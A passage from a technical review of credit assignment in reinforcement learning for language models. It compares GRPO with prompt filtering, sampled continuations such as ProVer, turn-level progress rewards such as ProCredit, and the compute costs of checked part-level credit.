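Even a nearly perfect update direction doesn't guarantee good training. A separate experiment used a higher learning rate and five times the standard weight on the sampled-continuation reward. The part of the update that GRPO couldn't have produced kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the reference direction, but accuracy fell from 25% to 12% and the model drifted far from its starting point. Smaller weights gave results within three points of GRPO's after the same number of updates.

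### Spending the compute on better prompts

A developer can also spend compute on choosing prompts instead of on improving the update from each one. A group is most likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers when the model solves the prompt about half the time, so methods such as the one in *ThinkPrior* (2026) select prompts of middling difficulty.

Singh and colleagues tested a filter that uses a linear critic to predict the model's success on 24 prompts for each update. It keeps the six prompts with predictions closest to one half and adds two at random. Scoring the candidates takes one pass through the model and generates no text.

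At equal tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model; at equal training time, it raised accuracy by 1.0 and 0.5 points. These gains held up with fresh seeds and on 1,543 further test problems, and choosing at random among the same candidates didn't reproduce them. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same set of prompts. DAPO's approach, which generates groups of answers and discards those where every answer gets the same reward, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points at equal tokens because the discarded text counts towards the budget.

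The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the standard learning rate, but accuracy didn't rise most where that share rose most, so a shortage of mixed groups may not be the main problem. The average difficulty of the candidate prompts was a better predictor of accuracy gains. When the model was likely to fail more than half of the candidates, the filter moved training towards easier prompts, and accuracy usually rose. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six preregistered tests. Aiming the filter at prompts with a predicted success rate of 25% eliminated the gain on both models.

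The filter mostly made learning faster. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with about 78% of the tokens, but training the smaller model for twice as long shrank the filter's lead from 1.9 points to a statistically insignificant 0.5. Doubling GRPO's learning rate helped the smaller model as much as the filter did. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO came within half a point of the filter when its learning rate started at double the usual value and fell to zero.

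### How far the result extends

All the mathematics responses in the matched-compute study were short, and its dense-reward comparisons at matched compute used only Qwen models. It cut responses at fixed token positions, so a segment could begin in the middle of an equation. A database query has more natural boundaries, and a continuation from the last clause would be short. The study also adapted published methods to its own training setup instead of reproducing them. The original VinePPO paper reported a saving in training time over PPO, using more continuations, cuts between reasoning steps and models already fine-tuned on the task.

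The token budget was also just large enough for about 50 updates with the reward that used the most tokens. On a much longer run, GRPO might level off and a slower method might catch up. Singh and colleagues found only a hint of this. With one continuation per cut, the model needed 25% more training time to match the accuracy GRPO had reached at the token budget, but this doesn't show that it would overtake GRPO.

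### Sampling in fewer places

A method can use sampled continuations more sparingly. Teng and colleagues cut only once per prompt. The model starts all its responses in parallel and pauses them at the same point, and the method keeps one of these openings. It then repeats the problem after the opening and has the model finish the response in several ways. The opening's reward is the average result of these completions. The finished responses also form an ordinary GRPO group, so the continuations serve as training data too.

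With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method improved average performance by 3.9% relative to the best alternative, using roughly as much compute per step as GRPO. Repeating the problem also lets the model ignore a bad opening, so better credit assignment may not be the only reason for the gain.

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use a second model to decide where to sample. Their method, ProVer, is for agents that act over many turns:

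1. It looks for groups of eight attempts with one, two or three successes and picks the shortest successful attempt.
2. A judge model compares this attempt with the failures and proposes up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
3. The agent continues eight times from just before those turns and eight times from just after them.
4. If the success rate is higher afterwards, the method adds the difference to GRPO's advantage for those turns. Otherwise it changes nothing.

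The judge therefore chooses where to look, and the amount of credit depends on real outcomes. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ProVer generated 2.4% more tokens than GRPO on household tasks, 11.6% more on online shopping and 16.8% more on question answering with a search tool. The judge cost between 4 and 11 cents per update. ProVer's average success rate across the three tasks was 64.4%, compared with 60.1% for GRPO and 60.6% for a version of SPO.

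Jung and colleagues also gave GRPO as many extra rollouts as ProVer used, and it averaged only 59.8%. The extra rollouts made GRPO's groups larger but left the number of updates at 100, whereas Singh and colleagues let GRPO make more updates, so the two results need not conflict. On the search task, each ProVer update took 2.25 minutes and each GRPO update 1.39, so GRPO could have made about 60% more updates in the same time, but nobody has run that comparison. The published scores average repeated evaluations and don't measure variation between training runs.

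The choice of location mattered. When random turns replaced the judge's proposals, the average fell to 59.7%, about the same as GRPO. However, keeping only positive estimates biases the bonus upward. If the success rate is 50% both before and after a useless segment, chance differences between the two sets of eight continuations still give that segment an average bonus of about 0.1.

### The same progress signal, credited to different units

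Some tasks let a developer measure progress without any sampling. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on AppWorld, whose tasks require changes in several simulated apps. A program normally checks the apps' final state. ProCredit runs the same checks after every turn and rewards each turn with 0.5 times the change in the share of checks passed.

Suppose a user wants the wake-up alarm moved earlier and two other alarms turned off. The agent reads the list of alarms, moves the wake-up alarm, turns off one of the others and then declares that it is finished. The attempt fails because it passes only two of three checks. Each useful change earns a reward of 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17. ProCredit credits each turn with all the rewards from that turn onward, which gives the four turns 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. Necessary early steps, such as reading the list, therefore get credit for the changes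 that follow them.

The method subtracts the average over all turns in the group from these totals, then adds an advantage that compares the whole attempt with the others. Among groups in which every attempt failed, 54.9% contained measurable differences in progress for the 4-billion-parameter model and 38.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

The experiments then apply the same progress signal to different units. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

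| Unit that gets the progress credit | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Whole attempt | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Turns grouped by the checks already passed | 64.7% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| Turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Token | 63.2% | 74.6% | 78.5% |

Turn-level credit beat token-level credit by 8.3 points for the smallest model and 3.6 points for the middle one, and the two were practically equal for the largest. Turn-level credit also beat whole-attempt credit at every size, which supports matching the unit to where the check detects progress.

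The checks measure only the change made by a full turn, so the token version spreads that reward evenly across the turn's tokens. If a turn with ten tokens earns 0.17, the first token's credit is 0.017 lower than in the turn version, and the last token's is 0.17 lower. These differences depend only on the token's position and contain no new information. The experiment is therefore good evidence against dividing credit more finely than the checker can measure, but not against SAPO, which has a separate check for each code token.

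The results of per-turn credit also depended on how later rewards were discounted. When Ma and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, task completion fell by about 3, 10 and 13 points for the three model sizes. Discounting gives early turns less credit in longer attempts, so the models learned to stop sooner and failed at the harder tasks.

### Checked credit is much cheaper than estimated credit

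The objection to sampled continuations hardly applies to parts that a program can check. An exact-match reward already needs the reference answer, and comparing three code tokens or eight fields with it separately takes a tiny fraction of the time the model needs to write them. For models that transcribe whole document pages, *P2TPO* (2026) found that scoring separate blocks of the page and assigning credit to them added about half a second per update, or 0.19% of the total time.

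Clause rewards add database work because parts of each query must be run separately. Even so, Lee and colleagues report that a training step with EXPO-SQL took 22% less time than one with GRPO, because the model writes one query per question instead of eight, which cuts generation by 5.4 seconds. A whole-query reward without groups would save the same time, so the comparison doesn't show that clause rewards make training faster. It does show that the clause checks add less time than the shorter generation saves.

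A method needs more compute when it has to work out which reasoning a checked part depends on. For AnchorCredit, Li and colleagues found that the extra pass through the model to extract its attention took 19.85 seconds per step, or 13.45% of the step time. Without that pass, the same processors could make about 16% more updates, a much smaller difference than the roughly twelvefold one with sampled continuations. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping*, by Li and colleagues, estimates each token's influence on the answer. Its gradient-based version made the update phase 1.4 times as long as GRPO's, and its token-masking version made it 4.2 times as long.

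When the model writes item codes without reasoning first, finding the value of a partial answer takes almost no extra compute. Under exact match, a correct prefix succeeds only if the model writes the remaining reference tokens, and the model already assigns those tokens probabilities. In the earlier example, the model follows 12 with 200 in 25% of cases and 12-200 with 7 in 40%, so the value after 12 is exactly 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, and no continuations need to be sampled. A wrong prefix has a value of 0. If the model does reason first, the same calculation works from the end of the reasoning onward, but estimating the value of partial reasoning still requires sampling or a critic.

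Low overhead doesn't prove that finer credit is worth using, and no published study seems to have compared part-level and whole-answer credit on structured outputs with exactly matched compute. Li and colleagues come closest, comparing the last checkpoint saved for each model within the first 22.65 hours of training. GRPO's checkpoint was from step 599, and AnchorCredit's was from step 400, after 19.15 hours. AnchorCredit had lower error than GRPO on both weight (26.1% vs. 30.9%) and dimensions (20.6% vs. 22.5%).

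AnchorCredit did better than GRPO with fewer updates and less time. But the comparison uses one training run per method, and GRPO's run was the one with the unusually high weight error. Against the average of GRPO's other two seeds, AnchorCredit's lead would be only about one point.
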